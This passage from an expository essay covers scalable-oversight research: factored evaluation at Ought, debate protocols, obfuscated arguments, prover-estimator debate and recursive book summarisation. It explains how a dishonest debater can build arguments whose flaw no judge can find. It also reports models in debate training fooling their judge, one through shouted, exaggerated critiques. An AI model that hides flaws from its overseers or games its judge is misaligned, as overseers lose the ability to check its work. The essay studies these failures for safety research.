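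Other settings gave much worse results. When Ought used the median rating and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and most steps got an average rating above 50% even when the claim was false.

The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so almost any judge who rated a step below 23% could get the whole argument rejected. Each depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings. If 2% of ratings were carelessly low, such a rule would reject about 48% of sound arguments with 32 ratings and about 95% of those with 150. A rule that catches false claims in a small tree can therefore be useless in a large one, unless judges become much more consistent.

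### Where the judges went wrong

To find out why the method failed, Ought examined its mistakes at a more ordinary setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. There, the system accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. The reasons for these mistakes are more direct evidence about splitting tasks than the accuracy figures are.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". Someone who saw only these quotations might reasonably think the claim was probably true. But the reviewer was calling adults in their twenties immature, and someone who had read the whole review would give the claim less than a 10% chance of being true.

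The evidence against the claim was spread over the review, which mentioned, for instance, that one of the group was a college graduate. The second expert knew this but could respond only with quotations totaling up to 200 characters, and no passage that short refuted the claim. Ought proposed letting experts rebut with claims of their own. The expert could then write "the activists are adults", and other judges could check the evidence for that separately. Since this fact was short enough to pass on, the failure was at least partly due to the experiment's rules.

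In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite the ban. All of these can be true while the main claim is false. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but nothing in the subclaims showed this, and the judges assumed the excitement was about the political statement. The second expert couldn't point out the missing evidence by quoting a sentence.

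Here the judges made their mistake when they combined subclaims that were individually sound. Asking what exactly the reviewer was excited about would have exposed the mistake, but H would have to think of that question. Ought also found that steps were still too complex in eight of the nine cases, and suggested larger trees with simpler steps. However, each additional step is another place where a judge can overlook a gap.

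Six of the twelve true claims that the system rejected had evidence that was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a small argument. In one review, a paragraph about a woman's humiliating encounters made clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did. An argument can summarise such a paragraph in a subclaim, but a judge who sees only a few quotations can't easily check whether the summary is fair. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, and better quality control could reduce such mistakes.

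### The dispute over small trials

Wentworth took the relay as confirmation that people are bad at dividing problems, but at least one supporter of amplification had also expected a poor result. Before the game began, Rohin Shah predicted that a hard problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours spread across 1,500 players. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer. A participant later told Wentworth that successes often happened roughly this way. If so, even some of the four solved problems may provide little evidence about how well people can divide problems.

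Shah remained optimistic because he expected amplification to approximate a vastly larger tree, whose reasoning might look nothing like a small team's. Rafael Harth observed that, on this view, amplification could work even if no group of people with limited time ever solved the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah agreed and added that Ought had looked for tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition can't work.

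Success in such a test is much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose an optimist thought a small group had a 10% chance of solving a hard problem, and a sceptic thought it had a 1% chance. A success would shift the odds by a factor of ten in the optimist's favour, while a failure would shift them towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. The failures of small groups therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But Shah's defence also means that the case for very large trees needs other evidence, since nobody can run a tree of that size with people.

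Small trials can still test whether a person with competent helpers gives better answers than the helpers do alone. They can also test whether adding a level to a tree improves its answers. Ought's film-review experiment was too small for this. An experiment with independent sets of claims at each depth would need roughly 330 claims per depth to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 65% to 75%, and more than 2,000 to detect one from 65% to 69%.

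Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, thought both sides could trade real-world examples in "an endless and uninteresting game". She was more interested in how the field could learn from results, for instance by having researchers state in advance what they would test. Wentworth replied that existing companies and professions offer far more evidence than experiments do, at much lower cost. This is true, but companies and professions rarely isolate workers or measure what dividing a task once more adds.

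### From people to language models

Ought ended its factored-evaluation experiments without a conclusive result. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* introduced Elicit, a tool that helps people make forecasts and break them into smaller questions. Ought wanted to make good reasoning widely available but wrote that "human work is too expensive" for this. It still listed factored cognition among the approaches that might help models exceed human performance, but called them "yet unproven".

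Models had also become more useful. In 2019, Ought mainly used people because it considered machine learning too weak for open-ended reasoning. It had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split factual questions such as which role a particular actress played in *Finding Nemo*. The system searched Google for answers to the parts and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On numerical estimates, such as the number of cells in a frog, the model's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many tasks without special training. Byun and Stuhlmüller describe how Ought used such models to turn Elicit into an assistant that searches and summarises scientific papers.

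By 2022, Ought regarded Elicit as a continuation of its experiments with people. The tool divided a scientific question into steps such as finding relevant papers, answering from each abstract and combining the answers. Ought's 2022 tutorial, *Factored Cognition*, describes programs called "recipes" that split tasks for language models so that people can supervise each step. The finished system still runs these steps, so recipes don't test distillation.

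*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual roles. A model divided the task, and people answered the parts where its confidence was low. The model also suggested editable answers to the parts where its confidence was high. The 416 participants judged 3,957 items, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Unlike most of Ought's participants, they knew the overall aim. Majority answers from groups of three were right 64.5% of the time with the model's help and 62.5% without it.

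Despite the small overall gain, people did worse where human judgment mattered most. Their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that the model got wrong when working alone, and from 89.7% to 84.9% on detailed unsafe plans. People often had little left to do except review the model's work. On the cultural knowledge questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open.

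Splitting the task may not have caused the loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from a different model without splitting the task, and accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell by a similar amount, from 36.7% to 20.6%. Seeing a model's answers may be enough to make people repeat its mistakes, and H could repeat X's mistakes in the same way. However, the comparisons were observational and can't establish the cause.

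## Arguments whose faulty step cannot be found: debates between people, and proofs

Ought's judges sometimes accepted a false claim because nobody could point out what was missing from the argument. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a human judge, and each is supposed to point out what is missing from the other's argument. Rewarding each model for winning encourages it to look for the weakest point in the other's case.

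### One path through the tree

Debate splits questions in much the same way as amplification. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function's steps to show that the value is right. The reviewer then objects to one step, which calls a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

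In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Elizabeth Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in mind, while the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. The judge only has to rule on the leaf they reach, however many the tree has. If a capable opponent who wants to win ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree.

Amplification avoids running the full tree by training a model to replace each subtree. Debate avoids it by letting an opponent choose which branch to examine, which only works if the opponent can tell which branch contains the flaw.

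### Debates about physics problems

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters argued about physics problems involving things such as icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to be able to solve the problems alone.

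Dishonest debaters won at first by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Debaters had to state explicit subclaims, and the debate continued on one of them. Debaters could also dispute whether the subclaims supported the main claim, which would have helped with the gaps that Ought's judges missed. To stop opponents from changing what they meant, a debater could question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. The teammate had to explain a statement without knowing which explanation would help their side later.

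The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally knowledgeable opponent couldn't find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that each particular step is probably fine.

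In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. The debater picks a subclaim that is substantial enough to support the wrong answer, would probably be true if that answer were right, and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then defends that subclaim with further subclaims chosen in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose that $F$ is false, and that $A$ is a statement that nobody can easily settle. The dishonest debater supports $F$ with two claims:

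$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

If $A$ is false, the first claim is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Exactly one of the two is therefore wrong, but you would have to settle $A$ to say which. The debater can then use another unsettled statement, $B$, to split the claim $A$:

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$$

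If $A$ is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on $B$. A third statement splits $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way. Two rounds of splitting give four claims and ten rounds give 1,024, but only one claim is false in each case. Someone who checks one of the 1,024 claims at random will almost always find it true.

### Why judges can't dismiss long arguments

A judge who distrusts every long argument in which each step has to be right can end up distrusting honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for one of the physics problems and reached around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaves, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest one. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable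 to expect that much confidence.

The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater presents a complicated argument as sound, and the other insists that it must contain a mistake. Every step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument, and almost every step is in the dishonest one.

An honest debater could try to show that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But the debater's reason for believing this may be an expert's intuition, which is hard to justify to the judge.

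This evidence comes from a small group of people who were actively looking for weaknesses in debate. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. When a reader asked whether they had had other experts look for the errors, one of the researchers replied that they had not done so systematically. The experiments therefore show that debaters can run into the problem in ordinary language, but not how often an expert seeing the arguments for the first time would be fooled.

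### Two claims about RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. Fast tests show that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, but they don't reveal what the factors are. Suppose that two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest one says yes, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one says no, picks a number $X$ and makes two claims:

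1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$, apart from itself.

They can't both be true. But an honest debater who could reliably say which was false could use the same ability to factor the number.

If $X$ is the square root of RSA-2048, both claims are obviously false, because one of the number's two prime factors is below the square root and the other is above it. A dishonest debater can avoid this by considering only candidates up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. Splitting this range in two makes exactly one of the claims false. The range contains about $2^{1024}$ numbers, so someone who could always tell which half held the factor would find it after about 1,024 splits. Nobody is known to be able to do this, and checking leaves at random would be hopeless.

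The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof of the test's reliability must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks one step from each argument, both steps will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. An honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more than failing to find the factors. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where the two sides didn't look so different. They also noted that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

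### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but H can produce an obfuscated argument by accident. In a comment on the 2020 post, Barnes explained that this happens when H splits a question into subquestions, including some that the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree with such a split can look just like a good one, and telling them apart sometimes requires opening every node.

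For example, H might want to know whether a planned 20-kilometre tunnel will run into unstable ground. X has learned from hundreds of earlier projects that tunnels of this length in this region nearly always do, but it can't predict where. H divides the route into 1,000 stretches of 20 metres and asks a copy of X whether each one is unstable. If only one stretch is unstable, copies that always answer "no" are right 99.9% of the time. From these answers, H wrongly concludes that the ground is stable everywhere.

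X would have given a better answer without the split, but distillation now trains it to give the worse one. Taking a majority vote on each stretch wouldn't help, because "no" is the most reasonable guess for every copy. H could instead ask for probabilities and be told that each stretch has a 0.1% chance of being unstable. If H treated the stretches as independent, H would calculate about a 37% chance that the route is stable, which is still far too high. The answers leave out X's knowledge that there is almost certainly an unstable stretch somewhere.

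More training on the leaf tasks would help if X could learn to read the soil surveys, but some questions need more computation than any feasible model can do. A person who splits the question about RSA-2048 into intervals will get a plausible answer for each interval but a wrong answer to the whole question.

The 2018 theorem that debate could solve any problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models would represent problems cleverly enough to find the right branch without it, but they stopped relying on this. If the debaters can't locate a flaw, the judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. They concluded that trustworthy arguments may have to be "small relative to the computation used during training".

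For example, suppose each claim splits into two and a false argument has a single flaw. At a depth of 20, the argument has about a million leaves. If the honest debater picks branches at random, a developer who runs a million debates can expect to catch the dishonest debater about once. At a depth of 40, that would take about a trillion debates. The arguments could still be far too large for a person to read, but developers would lose the exponential saving that made recursion attractive.

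### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 method, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The debater has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, so an opponent can look for flaws without being led into an intractable subproblem. The method is limited to arguments short enough to write down.

A post from the same year, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explores another idea, in which the second debater makes up a related problem with a planted answer. In the factoring case, this debater could multiply two secret primes and ask the opponent to find them. An opponent who fails has no good grounds for claiming to know which intervals contain factors. The post discusses when planting an answer works and when it doesn't.

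Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer asks the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover (Alice), makes the argument. The other, the estimator (Bob), only has to say how likely its parts are to be true. In the current version of the protocol, a debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
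2. Alice splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and they return to step 2.
5. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the remaining claim.

If a person finds the final claim true, let $z = 1$, and otherwise let $z = 0$. If Bob's probability for it was $p$, Alice's reward for the last round is

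$$a\,(z - p)$$

where $a$ is $1$ if she said that Bob's probability was too low, $-1$ if she said that it was too high, and $0$ if she accepted it. In earlier rounds, Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting how Bob's estimates for the subclaims will contradict his estimate for the claim above them. She also gets a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

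Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factors in any of ten intervals, with one subclaim for each interval. Bob knows that exactly one interval contains a factor, but not which one. He can therefore give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average reward is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. To get a positive average reward, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

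Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any dishonest strategy. For every such strategy, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than Alice and whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. But the guarantee has two practical limits. First, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. Second, the proof constructs Bob using a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, which nobody could run on a question that is too hard to check. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and developers would have to find him by training.

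### Arguments that survive a few errors

Honest provers can lose too. Suppose Alice truthfully says that all ten intervals are free of factors, because the number is prime. A dishonest Bob can give the same reply as before, that one of the ten claims is false and he doesn't know which. Alice can prove any one of them, but Bob's estimate for it was only ten percentage points off. If she splits that claim into ten more, he can spread the ten points over them and be off by one point on each. After six levels, he is off by only one in a million on each claim, even though he lied completely about the main one.

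To guarantee that honest provers win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require their splits to be stable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that any one subanswer is wrong. A split is $\rho$-stable if, however the errors coincide,

$$\Pr[\text{combined answer is wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The available rewards also grow by a factor of $\rho$ with each level down, so Bob's lie still costs him more than he gained from it. The value of $\rho$ depends on how the subclaims support the main claim:

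| Main claim | Value of $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| All of 10 subclaims are true | 10 |
| Most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and 66 do | About 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and 50 do | 50 |

With 66 papers in support, someone has to discredit 17 of them, about a quarter, to overturn the majority. With 50 in support, discrediting one is enough.

The protocol is safe even when an argument is unstable, because Bob can defeat Alice whenever she uses an unstable split, whether or not she is telling the truth. Developers can therefore use it without knowing which arguments are stable, but it will reject some correct answers.

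A long mathematical proof is the clearest case, since it fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims to be written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They would reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence, such as the claim that a drug works. Neither method covers arguments like those about the icebergs, which depend on many exact steps but are written in ordinary language.

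An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, and its proof of the main theorem had a faulty step. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

H could apply the same idea to the tunnel. The split into 1,000 stretches has a $\rho$ of 1,000, because one bad stretch changes the answer. H could instead ask X whether each of 30 similar tunnels ran into unstable ground. If X answered yes for 20 of them, four of those answers could be wrong and most of the 30 tunnels would still have run into it. H would learn that the new tunnel is risky, but not where to reroute it.

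This helps only if the pieces of evidence are at least partly independent. In their announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Thirty reports based on the same geological map could all be wrong together, and so could thirty answers from copies of one model.

### Barnes's objection

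Barnes was impressed by the technical work but argued, in a comment on the announcement, that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The original difficulty was accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being misled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol didn't solve the examples from the 2020 post.

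Irving agreed with her. The announcement had already said that the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving on debate, wasn't convinced. He thought the result should matter to the many people who knew about obfuscated arguments but hadn't realised that the problem could be limited to rejecting good arguments. He also expected models to apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to vaguer ones. In his view, debate only has to make that transfer more reliable with acceptable overhead.

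Barnes has the better case about amplification, because its purpose is to reach answers that people couldn't get otherwise, and a method that safely rejects most of them would make little progress. But she also gave reasons why the problem might be smaller than it looked in 2020. Her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. The honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. And a better protocol might recognise when debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch a flaw would be in. Mathematicians would know this for the proof of a primality test, but not for a list of intervals.

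Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could steer the argument toward points where Bob couldn't defend himself. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with consistent biases, and Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He noted that people like to be optimistic about new safety methods, which is a problem if they use debate to judge AI-written safety research.

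### A limit on what any such protocol can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and removes several of its weaknesses. Alice again splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim to continue with.

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, but no more than half do, she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she cites in support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie by checking one at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 support it, a single lie could be decisive, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to the split instead.

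In general, Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level, and so at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of reaching a false leaf at depth $d$. With 99 subclaims per split, a tree of depth 3 has 970,299 leaves, but if $\rho$ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a lie in each debate. He doesn't need to estimate any probabilities of truth, and the guarantee holds for each individual question rather than on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

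Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Even with the best available split, such a protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flawed subclaim. When every subclaim has to be true, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims, and $\rho^d$ is the number of leaves in the whole tree, so Barnes and Christiano's pessimism was justified for arguments of this kind. A better protocol would have to exploit some regularity in how people judge, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave out of their theorem. Real models learn such regularities, but nobody has shown that they are enough to find a hidden flaw.

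### Training experiments in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and got almost no improvement. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages, with a stronger language model in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, although it trained directly on the judge's verdicts. The prover hardly changed its behaviour and mostly earned negative rewards. In a sample debate, its subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each of them a probability of about 50%.

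Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in practice. They consider it structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Models that can't write a coherent split give the estimator nothing sensible to learn from, and the verdicts were also noisy. Guan and Hou say the results don't refute the theory. The trees were also shallow, and none of the tests involved arguments designed to hide a flaw.

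A larger experiment at Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes training in which Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a fixed language model, the judge, decides whether it is correct. When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and fell as she learned to fool the judge. With Bob, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first response, much as amplification keeps X and discards the tree.

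Bob also learned to fool the judge, by writing in capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in early runs that didn't limit the length of his critiques, so the researchers set a limit. The full paper (2026) reports limits of up to 150 words. It also reports that Alice fooled a weaker judge sooner when she trained alone, and that an extra round of debate could make up for the weaker judge. But a short limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error, which is the kind that matters most in a long argument. Since Bob criticised whole solutions, the experiment didn't test recursive splitting.

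In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with one-sided advice on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only if the judge was above a certain level of capability. H may similarly need to be good enough at a subject to benefit from an opponent's objections.

These experiments do not show how often capable models would produce obfuscated arguments, or how often a good opponent would be unable to answer them. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes wanted such studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. A study that found a small average improvement over a baseline could easily miss the few arguments that nobody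 can refute.

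## Training on human feedback: summaries of whole books

In 2021 a team at OpenAI tried recursive training on summarising whole novels, a task where no program could check the answers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut each book into short passages, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them, and then trained it to summarise its own summaries until only one was left. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

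Judging a summary of a novel takes a long time. Labellers, the people OpenAI paid to write and rate summaries, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. That is more than 50 times as long as they needed for one piece of the divided task. In the time they spent on about 100,000 pieces, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

### A tree of summaries

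The model could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program therefore divided each book, cutting at chapter ends and blank lines where it could. A typical tree looked like this:

| Level | What the model reads | Summaries per book | Maximum length of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
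| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

Only the leaf tasks use the book's original text. For context, the software also gives the model its summaries of earlier parts of the book from the same level, as many as fit. The same model handles every level, since each task is to summarize a piece of text.

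Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons were used to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. Each comparison of leaf summaries took about 1.8 minutes when labellers compared three summaries of a passage at a time, while reading a passage and writing a summary took 6.5 minutes. Comparisons also became more useful once the model was reasonably good. A small model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

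At the higher levels, labellers judged how well a new summary captured the model's summaries from one level down, without consulting the book. A label near the top of the tree therefore took about as much work as one at the bottom, but labellers could judge a summary accurate even if it repeated a mistake from the level below. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers check the original text when the inputs were confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler version because the model's context was short and checking would have given labellers more work.

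### Recursive reward modelling

The experiment also fits recursive reward modelling, a method that Leike had proposed with other researchers, mostly at DeepMind, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). People first use a reward model that learns from their feedback to train an agent $A_1$ on tasks they can judge alone. $A_1$ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$, and so on.

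Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so the person evaluating them gets help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The method assumes that judging a result is often easier than producing it, and the labellers' timings for short passages fit this assumption.

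The person has to split the evaluation to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, training can push endings in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of checks and another look for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ would lead to larger ones by $A_k$.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Amplification is usually described as splitting the task, and recursive reward modelling as splitting its evaluation. The book experiment does both at once, because the lower-level summaries answer the subtasks and also help a labeller judge the summary one level up.

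But the experiment simplified both methods. A program made the same kind of split every time, and neither the labeller nor the model could ask follow-up questions, which H can do in amplification.

### Training from the bottom up

Training began with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. Once the model's summaries of these looked reasonable, the researchers added the level-1 task that combines them. They called this small tree the first subtree. They trained on tasks from the full tree only later, and they moved to each new stage when they judged the model good enough.

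Training started at the bottom because each level supplies the next one's inputs. To get a label for a level-2 task, the software runs the best available model on the tasks below it, and a labeller then judges the result. The labeller's time is wasted if the leaf summaries make no sense.

This causes what the researchers call auto-induced distribution shift. After a round of training, the model writes slightly different leaf summaries, so its inputs at level 1 no longer look like the ones it trained on. The mismatch is worse higher up the tree and later in the book. The 2018 puzzle experiments discarded old answers quickly, but human labels were too expensive for that, so the book model kept training on all its past labels. Its reinforcement learning used trees that the starting model, or sometimes an older one, had produced in advance.

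The researchers generally found that more training on leaf tasks led to better-rated summaries at level 1, though they didn't measure this systematically.

### Results on 40 new books

In the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, because they were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for the human-written ones, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average was still well below the human average.

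Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the individual steps, as one would expect if errors compound with depth. The final raters were the first to see these errors because they had read the books. In one summary, which scored 2, a girl called Mo dies in a crash and two paragraphs later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. In the novel, *In an Instant*, Mo survives and her friend Finn dies, then watches over her family as a ghost. The summary never mentions Finn. Someone who hadn't read the novel could tell something was wrong, but not that the model had confused two characters.

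Training on the full tree gave no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as the full-tree models, and slightly better on BookSum, an existing set of book summaries. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues consider several explanations. Labellers agreed less often when the input summaries were incoherent, so labels from higher levels were noisier. The training schedule may also have been unbalanced. Leaves make up almost 90% of a typical tree but were only about a third of the reinforcement-learning tasks, and the best full-tree model lost some quality at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. The last model, however, got worse ratings at every level. The researchers couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug or bad luck, so the drop is weak evidence about recursion itself.

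The success of the first-subtree model is more informative. The model was trained on one level of combining and could handle two more, which is encouraging. But it had little new to learn at the upper levels, because summarising a list of summaries is much the same job at level 3 as at level 1. Like the 2018 puzzles, the experiment therefore shows that a model can apply one skill repeatedly, but not that it can progress through a long series of different skills.

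### What a fixed split loses

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. At every higher level of summary, the model would then treat the proposal as fact.

Other details look trivial until later in the book. A mystery may depend on an object mentioned once in chapter 2, and a good summary of chapter 2 would leave it out. Training can't correct this, because it rewards each summary only for how well it covers its own input, not for how much it helps the summary of the whole book.

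Themes that build up gradually are even harder. A novel might hint at growing resentment between two characters in 50 places, each too minor to include in a summary of its chapter. Ought's judges had a similar problem with film reviews whose meaning was spread across a paragraph. Labellers also complained that the model mixed up characters, handled flashbacks badly and missed the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

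Summaries of the six non-fiction books in the test did better, with five of them among the top seven by average rating. This may be because non-fiction books more often state their main points outright, so a short passage contains more of what a summary needs.

Some of these losses come from the fixed split rather than from splitting itself. A worker who could ask a copy that had read the previous pages "what is happening in this scene?" would probably have got the dance right. The researchers also ran a small test in which they told the model, at every level, which question about the book to answer. By their own count, the final output correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. However, this method requires running the whole tree again for each question.

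Another method is to keep one running summary and revise it after each passage, which lets the model connect a new event to an earlier one if the summary still includes it. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries by language models, found that combining summaries in a tree gives more coherent results than a running summary, but they may be less detailed.

### Now that models can read the whole book

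Models no longer have to split a book to read it. Whether they should depends on how much they lose by splitting and how much they lose by reading a very long text at once. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the performance of a split system, as a share of the ideal score, as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

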